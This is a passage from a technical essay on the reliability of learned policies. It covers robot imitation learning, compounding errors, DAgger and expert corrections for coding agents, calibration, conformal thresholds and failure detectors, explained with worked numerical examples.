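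A policy can learn to rely on an object's location instead of the object itself, or on the scene instead of the instruction. Failures from new camera views look more like a problem of missing data. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 91.1 per cent of trials from the usual viewpoint and 16.8 per cent from changed ones. The researchers rendered the same recorded moments from other viewpoints and trained on the matching pairs. Success from changed viewpoints rose to 79.8 per cent, and to 87.2 per cent when training also encouraged the same action for both views. The original recordings contained the right movements, but from a single viewpoint they couldn't show that those movements stay the same when the camera moves.

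Another solution is to give the policy a cue that the change doesn't affect. OpenVLA-OFT uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view stays the same when the outside camera moves. It succeeded in 59.7 per cent of trials from new views with the wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without it.

Newer policies do much better. *E0.5* (2026) reports that its policy, trained on ordinary LIBERO tasks and none of the variants, had an 88.8 per cent success rate across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, compared with 69.6 per cent for the original OpenVLA-OFT. The policy builds on a model that already represents scenes in three dimensions, which presumably helped it reach 84.4 per cent from changed viewpoints. Other policies still do markedly worse when the camera moves. In *ΔWAM* (2026), the success rate fell from 98.2 per cent on the original tasks to 87.8 per cent across the variants,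 and to 60.9 per cent with a moved camera. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a policy that fell from 96.8 to 80.0 per cent overall, and to 65.7 per cent with a moved camera.

Policies still fail much more often under a wider set of disturbances. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies on 22 disturbances, including blurred images, delayed commands and instructions with distracting text. Success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. Some disturbances, such as covering part of the image, remove information that any policy would need, so failure there doesn't show that a policy learned the wrong cue. Distracting text is a more informative test. Five of the seven policies kept at least 60 per cent of their success with it, but OpenVLA-OFT kept almost none, although it kept about two thirds with other changes to the instruction. Irrelevant words can evidently disrupt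 this policy even though it sometimes does well with no instruction.

### Chance and weak regularities

A failure doesn't prove that a policy learned the wrong thing, because even the best action can fail. Suppose a poker player can pay 20 for a one-in-four chance of winning 100. The bet loses three times out of four but gains 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 20 = 10 on average. This is why Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment. The average gain would stand out clearly from luck only after about a hundred such bets, so one evening's results aren't enough to judge a poker policy.

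Hogarth and colleagues likewise classify a noisy environment as kind if the noise is random. Predictions there may be less accurate than in some wicked environments, but random errors tend to cancel out as experience grows, while a systematic mismatch like the missing Monday pattern does not.

Machines can also use regularities that are too weak for people to pick up, which helps explain why they were less accurate than clinicians in only 8 of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed. Kahneman and Klein note that none of these studies showed clinicians missing a strong cue that the algorithm had found.

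Machines can also gain from consistency. Suppose a clinician's implicit rule has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, but the clinician applies it unevenly, so the judgements have a correlation of 0.7 with the rule. If the unevenness is random, the judgements have a correlation of only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 with the outcome. A program that applies the same rule every time keeps the full 0.3, which is about 43 per cent higher but still accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

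Algorithms have largely replaced loan officers in deciding on personal loans, and Kahneman and Klein consider the results fairer, faster and cheaper. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would default, and an algorithm rejects the 100 with the worst scores, 15 of whom would have defaulted. Rejecting 100 at random would catch about 5. Among the 900 accepted applicants, the default rate falls from 5 to 3.9 per cent. The lender has good reason to trust the algorithm's average results, but a rejection is weak evidence about a particular person, since 85 of the 100 rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, an agent acting on weak cues may deserve trust with thousands of small decisions but not with a single irreversible one.

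Robot policies may not share this advantage in consistency. Lewis Goldberg's diagnostic formulas had only 11 inputs, whereas a robot policy receives thousands of pixels. Two views of the same table can lead it to different movements. It repeats a movement exactly only when the input is identical, which hardly ever happens outside a simulator.

Even a good algorithm can become obsolete. Kahneman and Klein advise using one only where conditions are unlikely to change much, and monitoring both its performance and its environment. They admit that this monitoring is hard to sustain, because people become less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions.

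### Are language models limited to kind environments?

*Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (Wheeler and Jeunen, 2025) applies Hogarth's distinction to language models. It compares these models to procedural memory, the kind that lets a pianist play a practised piece, and concludes that the models "have no way to successfully navigate wicked learning environments". Its example is a shopping chatbot whose customer leaves right after getting a recommendation. The customer may be dissatisfied, distracted or undecided, and a model that keeps no memory between sessions can't connect this exit with earlier visits.

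The example shows a real problem, but a person who saw only the exit couldn't interpret it either. The chatbot as a whole lacks memory of earlier visits, and engineers can add it without changing the language model. An agent that saves notes on each visit and reads them at the next would have the history it needs. Wheeler and Jeunen acknowledge that a system can put earlier interactions back into the prompt, though they doubt this is enough.

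Their labels are also too broad. They count medical diagnosis as wicked, but Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly high-validity field and expect a physician to be skilled at some diagnoses and not others. A language model could likewise be reliable at recognising a common error message but not at guessing why a customer left. Applying Hogarth's definition means comparing what the model learned from with the particular task it now has.

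Wheeler and Jeunen support their answer of "no" with an argument and a design, but no experiment. Their design adds a separate component that tries different approaches on customers and uses model-free reinforcement learning to keep updating its estimates of what works. Their proposal for wicked environments is therefore a form of learned intuition that keeps learning after deployment. This could well help when customers' tastes change, as long as the results of each attempt are informative.

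### Errors in neighbouring domains

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, looks at problems that resemble an expert's usual ones but have different causes. He theorizes that familiar vocabulary and patterns trigger the expert's usual reasoning, and that nothing feels unusual enough to prompt a second look. Careful thought may not help, because the expert still uses the same unsuitable concepts. He predicts that experts will do worse on these problems than novices, who approach them more cautiously.

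Mars extends the idea to AI systems that send each request to one of several specialised models. The system may choose the wrong specialist because a request looks familiar, or it may have no suitable specialist. For example, a question about a drug's patent might go to a medical model because it contains many medical words. Mars expects the answers in such cases to be fluent and confident but wrong about cause and effect.

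Mars presents no new data, and some of the evidence he cites supports only a weaker claim. Surgeons recommend surgery more often than internists do for the same patients, but this alone doesn't show which group is wrong. The political experts Philip Tetlock studied forecast about as well as untrained newspaper readers, which shows that their expertise didn't help but doesn't show that it made their forecasts worse.

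The robot tests support part of the theory, since a familiar scene triggered a familiar movement in the wrong circumstances. They don't show that training made the policies worse than novices, because an untrained policy would also fail to pick up the sauce. The puzzle-trained chess network of Miłosz and colleagues comes closer to showing this kind of harm, since extra training made it worse at ordinary games.

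### Testing which cue a policy uses

To find out whether a policy uses a stable cue, researchers have to separate that cue from others that would have worked equally well in training. Suppose a robot learned to fetch a can of soup that always stood on the left of the table, with a can of sauce on the right. The stable rule is to find the can that the instruction names, but the policy may have learned to reach left, or to find the soup whatever the instruction. Researchers can test the robot by asking for either the soup or the sauce, with the cans in their original positions or swapped. Of these four combinations, the robot saw only one in training, a request for soup with the soup on the left.

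| Test scene | Correct reach | If the policy always reaches left | If the policy always finds the soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for soup, soup on the left | Left | Left | Left |
| Asked for soup, soup on the right | Right | Left | Right |
| Asked for sauce, soup on the left | Right | Left | Left |
| Asked for sauce, soup on the right | Left | Left | Right |

Both shortcuts succeed in two of the four scenes, so an average score of 50 per cent wouldn't distinguish them, but the pattern of reaches does. A policy that follows the stable rule should change its reach when the position of the named can changes, and keep it when only irrelevant details change.

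The policy must carry out the whole movement itself because, as the brake-light example shows, its accuracy on recordings can reveal little about how it will act. The researchers should also run each scene with an irrelevant change, such as a new tablecloth. If the policy fails then too, it may be struggling with any unfamiliar image, not specifically with the can's position. If they later add all four scenes to the training data, they will need to test it on new objects in new places, because it may have memorised four scenes instead of one.

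## Whether feedback covers the agent's own mistakes

A robot may reach for the right can and still knock it over. Whether it then responds sensibly depends on what it learned about toppled cans in training. Expert demonstrations may show it very little about them, because experts seldom knock cans over.

Kahneman and Klein's condition for skill was rapid, unequivocal feedback. For machines, what the feedback measures matters as well as how quickly it arrives. Behaviour cloning provides immediate feedback because every recorded action is a label, so a trip of 100 actions supplies 100 labels. But these labels measure only whether the learner agrees with the expert in situations the expert reached. They don't measure whether the trip succeeded, and situations that only the learner gets into have no labels. Reinforcement learning does measure success in the learner's own situations, but the result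 may arrive only at the end of the trip, without showing which action caused it.

### Clear feedback that misleads

Kahneman and Klein retell a story from Hogarth about a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of the patients he picked out did fall ill, because he was infecting them.

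His feedback was clear, and faster results would only have convinced him of his skill sooner. To find out whether he had any, he needed to see what happened to patients he suspected of being ill but didn't touch.

The hospital robot could have the same problem. Suppose the porters notice whenever it takes the detour, and park their trolleys in the free left corridor. A camera check a minute later shows the corridor blocked, so the log records the detour as the right choice every time. Engineers could expose the error by making the robot turn left on a few randomly chosen trips when its policy favours the detour.

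### Which action deserves the credit

When feedback comes late, the learner has to work out which of its actions mattered, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose a delivery robot learns only at the end whether a delivery succeeded, and one early choice raises the chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent. The robot needs about 100 deliveries with each option before the difference is twice its standard error. Every other choice on the route needs the same kind of comparison.

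A common remedy is to estimate the chance of success after every action and credit each action with the change in that estimate. The searchless chess network did this in self-play. If the robot's estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.2 just after it picks up a box, picking up that box was probably the mistake, even if the ward won't reject the delivery for another ten minutes.

The estimates have to come from finished deliveries, and they can use only what the robot observes. If the robot can't read the label on the box, its estimate stays at 0.9 until a nurse opens the box on the ward. The robot's last action, handing over the box, then gets the blame.

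### From one mistake to many

The usual analysis of compounding error goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Take a task of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps in the situations the expert visits. The chance that it makes at least one mistake during a run is then at most Tε. After that mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case every remaining step costs the full 1. There are at most T of those steps, so

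J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T × Tε = J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a run. No better formula covers every case, because in some problems the cost really does grow with the square of the length.

A policy that slips with probability 0.01 per step and never recovers is a simple example. Once it has slipped, every later step counts as a mistake too, so the chance of being off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over 100 steps gives about 37 expected mistakes. If the policy recovered at once, it would expect only 100 × 0.01 = 1. Between these extremes, the result depends on the chance of getting back on course at each step:

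| Chance of recovery at each step | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2 |
| 10% | 8.4 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| Immediate recovery | 1.0 |

Even a small chance of recovery prevents most of the mistakes that would otherwise follow a slip. Halving the slip rate to 0.005 without recovery would still leave about 22 mistakes, far more than a policy that slips twice as often but has a 10 per cent chance of recovering at each step. Collecting more perfect demonstrations mainly lowers the slip rate. Raising the chance of recovery usually requires training data that includes situations that follow a slip.

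### Labels for the learner's own situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect such data, called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
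3. The expert says what it would have done in each situation the policy reached.
4. These labels join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.

The designers repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation. In some versions, the expert takes control part of the time in early rounds, so that a bad first policy doesn't fill the data with useless situations.

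The guarantee for DAgger is

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

Here u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε′ is the error rate of the best available policy on situations from all the rounds. The guarantee needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. It also assumes a bowl-shaped training loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have.

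With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the main term is 1 if u is 1, 5 if u is 5, and 100 if u is 100. In the last case, DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. A robot that drifts towards a wall can steer back, so its u is small. If a robot drives down a staircase, u is large because it can't get back up, and expert advice on what to do at the bottom doesn't help much. DAgger's error rate may also be higher than cloning's, because its data covers a wider range of situations and a simple policy may fit it less well.

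Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. With ordinary cloning, more laps by the human expert did not improve the driving, because the laps were similar and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about one lap each, and never fell after 15 rounds.

The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planner that could simulate the game exactly. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but they were then given the planner's labels for that position and learned to jump. They eventually got about 3,000 units through stages that averaged about 4,250 units.

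DAgger requires the expert to label a lot of data. The Mario experiment used 5,000 data points in each of 20 rounds, which is easy for a planner but would be very tedious for a porter labeling camera pictures. The learner also has to make mistakes during training, and a hospital may not want that to happen in its corridors.

### When demonstrations are enough

Interaction with the expert isn't always necessary. Foster and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which behaviour cloning performs no worse on longer tasks. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy, and training must use a suitable loss, such as the log-probability of the expert's actions. The total score must also stay on a fixed scale as the task gets longer, as it does when a delivery either succeeds or fails. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) takes this result as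 its starting point.

A simplified case shows how the limit on the learner's loss can be independent of the length of a run. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and its policy is one of 1,000 candidates. The learner gets 1,000 complete demonstrations and discards any candidate that doesn't match all of them. If a candidate would depart from the expert somewhere in more than 1 per cent of runs, the chance that it matches every demonstration is below 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that any such candidate remains is below 5 per cent. The learner will therefore very probably choose a policy that departs from the expert in at most 1 per cent of runs. Even if each departure ruined the run, the learner would lose at most 1 per cent of the possible score.

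The number of steps doesn't appear in this calculation, because a longer demonstration also supplies more labels. This doesn't conflict with the T²ε formula, which takes the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues studied how small the errors become after a given number of demonstrations.

### Small errors in continuous movement

The argument depends on the policy's action exactly matching the expert's. That is possible with chess moves, but no policy will exactly match continuous actions such as steering angles. If steering at 12.01 degrees counted as a mistake when the expert chose 12, ε would be close to 1 and the T²ε formula would be useless. With continuous actions, the important questions are how close the policy comes to the expert's action and whether small differences shrink or grow.

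Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that they can grow exponentially, even in a world that looks harmless. Suppose a robot arm should follow a straight line, and a spring halves any deviation x at each step. The expert removes the rest with a correction of −0.5x:

next deviation = 0.5x + correction

The recorded arm starts on the line and stays there, so every recorded correction is zero. A policy that responds to a deviation x with a correction of +0.6x fits these recordings with zero error. But when the policy runs alone, each step turns a deviation of x into 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x, so a slip of 1 millimetre grows to about 12 centimetres in 50 steps.

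A cautious learner could avoid this by never correcting anything and leaving the work to the spring. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed pairs of worlds in which that option is unavailable. Both worlds are stable if left alone, but the demonstrations aren't enough to tell them apart. Any smooth, predictable policy that copies the expert well on the recorded data makes one of them unstable. In a simulation of such a world, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors within 30 steps, and doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy.

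The theorem establishes that such worlds exist, so it doesn't imply that every robot will fail. It also doesn't cover policies that are not smooth, that remember earlier observations, or whose randomness varies strongly with the situation. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations can prevent the problem too. But if the world itself magnifies deviations, no method using only the expert's undisturbed runs can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

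Many robot policies round each movement to one of a fixed set of values, which makes exact agreement possible again. The rounding also introduces errors, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* analyses how they spread over a run.

### Sequences of actions and added noise

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) proves that two fairly simple changes can keep errors from growing exponentially without asking the expert anything further.

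One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before taking another observation. Suppose the policy for the arm predicts four actions at a time. The expert's correction brings the arm back to the line in one step, so the other three corrections are zero. Even if the policy gets the first one wrong and turns a 1-millimetre deviation into 1.1 millimetres, the spring then halves the deviation in each of the next three steps, to about 0.14 millimetres. If the policy took a new observation and corrected at every step, the deviation would grow to 1.46 millimetres over the same four steps.

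Looking less often can help because each look gives a faulty policy another chance to react badly to its own error. Chunking works when deviations shrink without the policy's help, as they often do in robot arms, where a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards the commanded position. If deviations doubled at each step instead, four steps without a correction would turn 1 millimetre into 16. A robot halfway through a sequence also can't respond when someone bumps the table.

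The other change is to add noise to the demonstrations. While the expert works, a program adds a small random push to each movement, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. If a push moves the arm 2 millimetres off the line, the expert moves it 1 millimetre back. That one record rules out the policy that would have moved it 1.2 millimetres further away. This method also works where the environment magnifies deviations, as long as the expert can keep them under control.

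With 100 demonstrations of a simulated tool-hanging task, slightly longer sequences greatly raised the success rate. In a simulated running task, noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly go back to the expert. With a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than noise alone, because the learner's poor runs led to unhelpful situations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the expert doesn't need to see the learner's mistakes, as long as the demonstrations cover the directions in which small errors would grow.

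The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the world, the policy and the data.

| Setting | What the theorem assumes | Effect of a longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with a given error rate | Nothing about recovery after a mistake | Extra cost can grow with the square of the length |
| DAgger | Labels for the learner's situations, and an expert who can recover cheaply | Extra cost grows in proportion to the length |
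| Cloning with exact matching | The learner can represent the expert, and the total score has a fixed scale | No penalty for length |
| Cloning continuous actions | A smooth, predictable policy and the expert's undisturbed runs | Error grows exponentially in some worlds |
| Action sequences | A world that reduces deviations by itself | No exponential growth |
| Noise in the demonstrations | An expert who can steady the world | No exponential growth |

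### A learner too small to copy the expert

The requirement that the learner can represent the expert's policy often isn't met in practice, for instance when engineers train a small model to copy a large one. Viano and colleagues found that interaction has a further benefit when it isn't met.

Suppose two corridors are equally fast, and the porter chooses between them by a complicated habit that depends on who is on duty. A policy that copies the porter has to learn that habit, but a value function only has to rate the corridors the same, and a much smaller network might be enough for that.

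OVI, the algorithm from Viano and colleagues, uses this difference. It builds the policy one time step at a time, without ever seeing a score. For each step, it runs the policy it has learned so far and asks the expert what to do in the situations that come up. It then alternates between two updates. The first picks, from a set of candidate value functions, the function that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the learner's. The second makes the learner more likely to take actions that this function rates highly. If the true value function is among the candidates, and eventually no candidate gives the expert more than a small advantage, the learner must be doing nearly as well as the expert.

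Viano and colleagues also proved that recordings alone can't replace asking the expert questions. In their example, even with only two candidate value functions, the number of recordings needed grows with the number of possible situations. A learner that matches the expert's score by acting differently may reach situations that the recordings don't cover.

In four simulated control tasks, the expert's network had 64 units in each of two layers, while the learners' networks had between 2 and 64 per layer. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full size and got worse as the network shrank. OVI did best at every size. DAgger got worse even though it had labels for the situations it reached itself. It was still trained to reproduce the expert's exact choices, including those that made no difference to the result. The tasks were small, though, and the experiments used a simplified version of OVI.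 The guarantee for the full version allows the number of questions to grow with the fifth power of the task's length.

### Corrections for a software agent

Language-model agents have a particular problem with their own mistakes because the input for each action includes a record of everything they have done. After a mistake, an agent works from a history that no expert would have produced.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far software-repair agents diverged from the expert model they were trained to copy. They ran the agents and the expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 times each on each of ten problems. They then converted each run's history into a list of numbers and compared the agents' lists with the expert's. The gap shrank a little over the first ten turns, widened sharply until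 about turn 30, and kept widening after that.

To address this, they let the student start a problem and hand it over to the expert at a random point within the first 30 turns. The expert continued from the student's history with no indication that another model had written it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the fix. The student was trained to imitate only the expert's part, and only in runs whose final code passed the tests. DAgger collects a single expert action in each situation, but here the expert finishes the job, so a test can check whether its correction worked.

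The student was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had already learned from 2,000 expert runs. The researchers tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Further training | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The last mixture, with repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |
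| The last mixture, also copying the student's own steps | 31.8% |

The student trained on the mixture with corrections solved 20 more issues than the one trained on almost the same number of expert runs alone. Luck in a single training run could account for part of that gap. But the student trained on the smaller mixture also did better than the one trained on the 3,000 expert runs, with about a third less data, and a 7-billion-parameter student showed a similar pattern. The best agents of late 2026 are far stronger than these students, so the comparison between kinds of data is more informative than the scores.

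The last two rows of the table show the credit assignment problem: a run can pass the tests even if some of its steps aren't worth copying. Passing runs in which the agent had read the same files over and over made up only 3.6 per cent of the data, but leaving them in removed almost half of the improvement. Copying the student's own steps from successful runs removed nearly all of it.

Lauffer and colleagues also compared training on early and late handovers, using equal amounts of data. Agents solved 31.0 per cent of issues after training on handovers within the first seven turns, and 32.6 per cent after training on handovers after turn 15. This is consistent with agents learning more from the expert's responses to larger errors, but the difference is only eight issues.

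### Driving in a closed loop

In closed-loop training, a policy's actions determine what it sees next. With most recorded driving data, the policy predicts the steering for one picture, but the next picture shows where the human driver went, whatever the policy predicted.

Suppose a policy keeps a car's heading 0.1 degrees too far to the left. In tests on recordings, the error looks trivial and never grows, because each new picture shows the road from where the human driver was. On the road at 15 metres per second, the car drifts left by about 2.6 centimetres each second. If it has 85 centimetres to spare on that side, it crosses the line after about 33 seconds, unless the policy has learned to steer back.

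A simulator can let the car drift during training, so the training data includes views from the edge of the lane. An expert's labels or a penalty for leaving the lane can then teach the policy to return. The training goal also changes from driving like a human to staying on the road and arriving. In the kart game, a driver trained with a form of closed-loop training never fell off the track, while one trained without it kept falling off.

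Closed-loop training brings back the problem of late feedback, since a collision may result from a lane change ten seconds earlier. It also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. If the other cars repeat recorded movements, a policy that brakes earlier than the original driver may be hit from behind by a car that would have slowed down in reality. If the simulated drivers always give way, the policy learns to push in. Its feedback would then resemble the typhoid doctor's, clear and consistent but produced by the training setup.

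### Testing the policy on its own

Agreement with the expert can't distinguish the policy that averages 37 mistakes from the one that averages a single mistake, since both make mistakes at the same rate in the expert's situations. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* reports a similar problem even within a single training run. Small random variations between training updates hardly changed the cloning error, but they caused sharp swings in how well the policy did when it acted over many steps. An engineer who chose among saved versions by cloning error alone could therefore easily pick a bad one. Averaging the network's parameters over recent updates was surprisingly effective at reducing the swings.

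The measurement that matters is how often the policy completes the whole task on its own. Ordinary runs may still reveal little about recovery, because a good policy seldom makes mistakes. Suppose two delivery policies each make a mistake on 2 per cent of trips, but one recovers from 95 per cent of its mistakes and the other from only 20 per cent. In 100 trips, each would make about two mistakes, so their results would probably look similar. Over 10,000 trips, the first would fail about 10 times and the second about 160 times.

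Deliberately disturbing the agent reveals the difference much sooner. Testers can push the arm off its path, turn the robot to face the wrong way, or undo a step it has just completed, so that every trial tests recovery. The tests should also include situations the policy got itself into, since random pushes may never put the agent right against an obstacle, where Mario got stuck.

It's also worth letting the expert try to recover from the same situations. If the expert succeeds where the policy fails, the training left out something the policy could have learned, and corrections or noisy demonstrations may supply it. If the expert also fails, as it would once the medicines have fallen down the lift shaft, the policy has to avoid the first mistake.

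## Whether the agent recognises the limits of its competence

To avoid a mistake it can't undo, an agent needs a sign that it is about to fail. Kahneman and Klein think people can notice when a situation is unusual, but mostly can't tell when their own hunches are faulty. Some physicians notice when a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness, and then search deliberately for the diagnosis. But people don't know where their hunches come from, so a skilled hunch and a poor one can feel the same.

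Kahneman and Klein use a puzzle to show that people can fail to notice when their intuition is wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. About half of the students at top American universities got this wrong, as did about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones, although checking takes seconds. The puzzle doesn't look strange, so nothing prompts them to check. Professionals with fractionated expertise, who are good at only part of their job, can likewise fail to notice when a task lies just outside that part.

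### Unfamiliar inputs and doubtful actions

Machines can have a version of each signal. An *anomaly score* measures how much the current observation differs from the training data, and corresponds to the physician's sense that a case is odd. A *confidence score* measures how strongly the policy favours its chosen action, such as the 0.95 that the cloned hospital robot gives to turning left.

An unfamiliar input can be harmless. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, built a detector that compares each camera image with successful demonstrations. It flagged a dropped soldering iron, but also stray screws on the worktable and a person walking past in the background. They therefore added a vision-language model that compares each flagged image with the matching moment in a demonstration and assesses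 whether the difference threatens the task. With this filter, the system flagged 85.8 per cent of the images that showed a failure and passed 74.8 per cent of those that did not. About one harmless image in four therefore still raised an alarm, and a robot would be interrupted too often if it stopped at every alarm.

An agent can also fail in a situation that looks familiar. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures of vision-language-action models, shows robot arms that missed the object they were reaching for but went on to the placing movement. A closed gripper beside an object is common in the training data, so a single image of the failure may contain little that looks wrong.

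A policy's confidence is a poor predictor of whether it will fail. *SAFE* tested several confidence measures based on the probabilities that two policies gave to their outputs. It scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The measures reached 48 to 56 per cent on familiar tasks and 54 to 62 per cent on new ones. A small network that used the policies' internal activity as input reached about 77 per cent on the same new tasks, so the policies evidently contained information about failure that their confidence didn't reflect.

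### Calibration and disagreement

A policy has good calibration if its stated confidence agrees with its actual success. Of 200 turns that the hospital robot makes with 80 per cent confidence, about 160 should be right. If only 130 are, the robot is overconfident, and engineers can correct its figures using a separate set of trips. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. If the raw scores for left and right are 2 and 0, the probability of left is

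e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88

With T = 2, the scores become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. Engineers choose the value of T that best fits the recorded results.

This correction never changes which action the policy prefers. With only two actions, it also doesn't change which decisions look more doubtful than others. It makes the confidence figures more accurate on average but no more useful for picking out mistakes. A robot that succeeds on 90 per cent of its trips and reports 90 per cent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to stop. Calibration can also fail, for example if the robot's confidence matches its success rate by day but it succeeds less often at night.

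Another signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting settings. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and disagree where data are missing, which is why Labiosa and Hanna could use an ensemble to decide when to plan. But networks trained on the same misleading data can make the same mistake. If the soup was on the left in every demonstration, five networks may all reach left after someone swaps the cans, and the ensemble will appear certain even though it is wrong.

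Running several large policies at once takes a lot of computation, so some detectors sample several actions from a single policy and measure how much the actions vary. *SAFE* found that drawing ten samples made one policy about 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower. Detectors using this variation had an average AUROC of 62 to 71 per cent on new tasks, compared with 78 per cent for the network that read internal activity.

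### Choosing the threshold for an alarm

All these scores need a threshold above which the agent raises an alarm. *Conformal prediction* sets it from past cases in a way that limits false alarms. Suppose engineers record 100 successful trips and note the highest warning score on each. They want at most 10 per cent of future successful trips to set off the alarm. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

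⌈(100 + 1) × (1 − 0.10)⌉ = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91

where the brackets mean rounding up. The 91st smallest score becomes the threshold.

This works whatever the distribution of the scores. If a new successful trip is the same kind of trip as the first 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, a chance of 10/101, or 9.9 per cent. With the 90th score as the threshold, the chance would be 11/101, which is slightly too high. A stricter limit needs more data, and a limit of 1 per cent needs at least 99 successful trips.

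The guarantee covers only successful trips. A detector that produced random numbers would also keep to the 10 per cent limit on false alarms, but it would catch only about 10 per cent of failures. An alarm also does not mean that failure is 90 per cent likely. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trips fail and the detector catches 18 of them, while 98 of the 980 successful trips set off false alarms. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are real.

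The guarantee also assumes that new successful runs resemble the calibration runs, but this assumption fails in unfamiliar conditions. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on real robots that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. They then crumpled the towel to be folded and put a blue spatula beside it, and replaced the white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds from familiar runs, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of those alarms may have been reasonable. New thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but engineers can set those only once they know the new conditions. *SAFE* also had too many false alarms when it applied thresholds from familiar tasks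 to new ones, exceeding the target on three of five benchmarks.

A robot can also use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applied it to a planner based on a language model. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method produces a set of possible actions, and a person steps in if the set is ambiguous. If someone sent the hospital robot to "the laboratory" and the hospital had two, both might remain in the set, and the robot would ask which one.

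### Detectors for robot failures

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs. Its most consistent version trains a network to turn ordinary observations into random noise of a standard size. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce noise that is too large, so the detector uses the size of the noise as its warning score. The threshold changes during the run because normal scores may be higher at some stages of a task than at others.

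The detector in *SAFE* also learns from failures. It works because failing runs can produce similar internal activity even when the tasks differ. In one simulated run, the activity moved into the region typical of failures when the robot dropped a pot. On a real robot, where the 13 tasks were more varied, the failures seemed to have less in common, and the detector did much worse.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use a world model to monitor a reactive policy. The model learns what the camera normally shows four steps after a given series of images and commands, and the system raises an alarm when the actual image differs greatly from this. This can reveal failures in which each image looks normal but the change from one to the next does not. The robot gets some of the benefit of a world model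 without planning.

The table gives each system's main results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of failures that set off the alarm and the percentage of successes that don't, so guessing gives 50 per cent here too.

| Detector | Accuracy | Timing of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots | On average, before a successful run would have ended |
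| *SAFE* | AUROC of 78% on new simulated tasks and at most 64% on new real ones | Early in some simulated runs, possibly before the failure |
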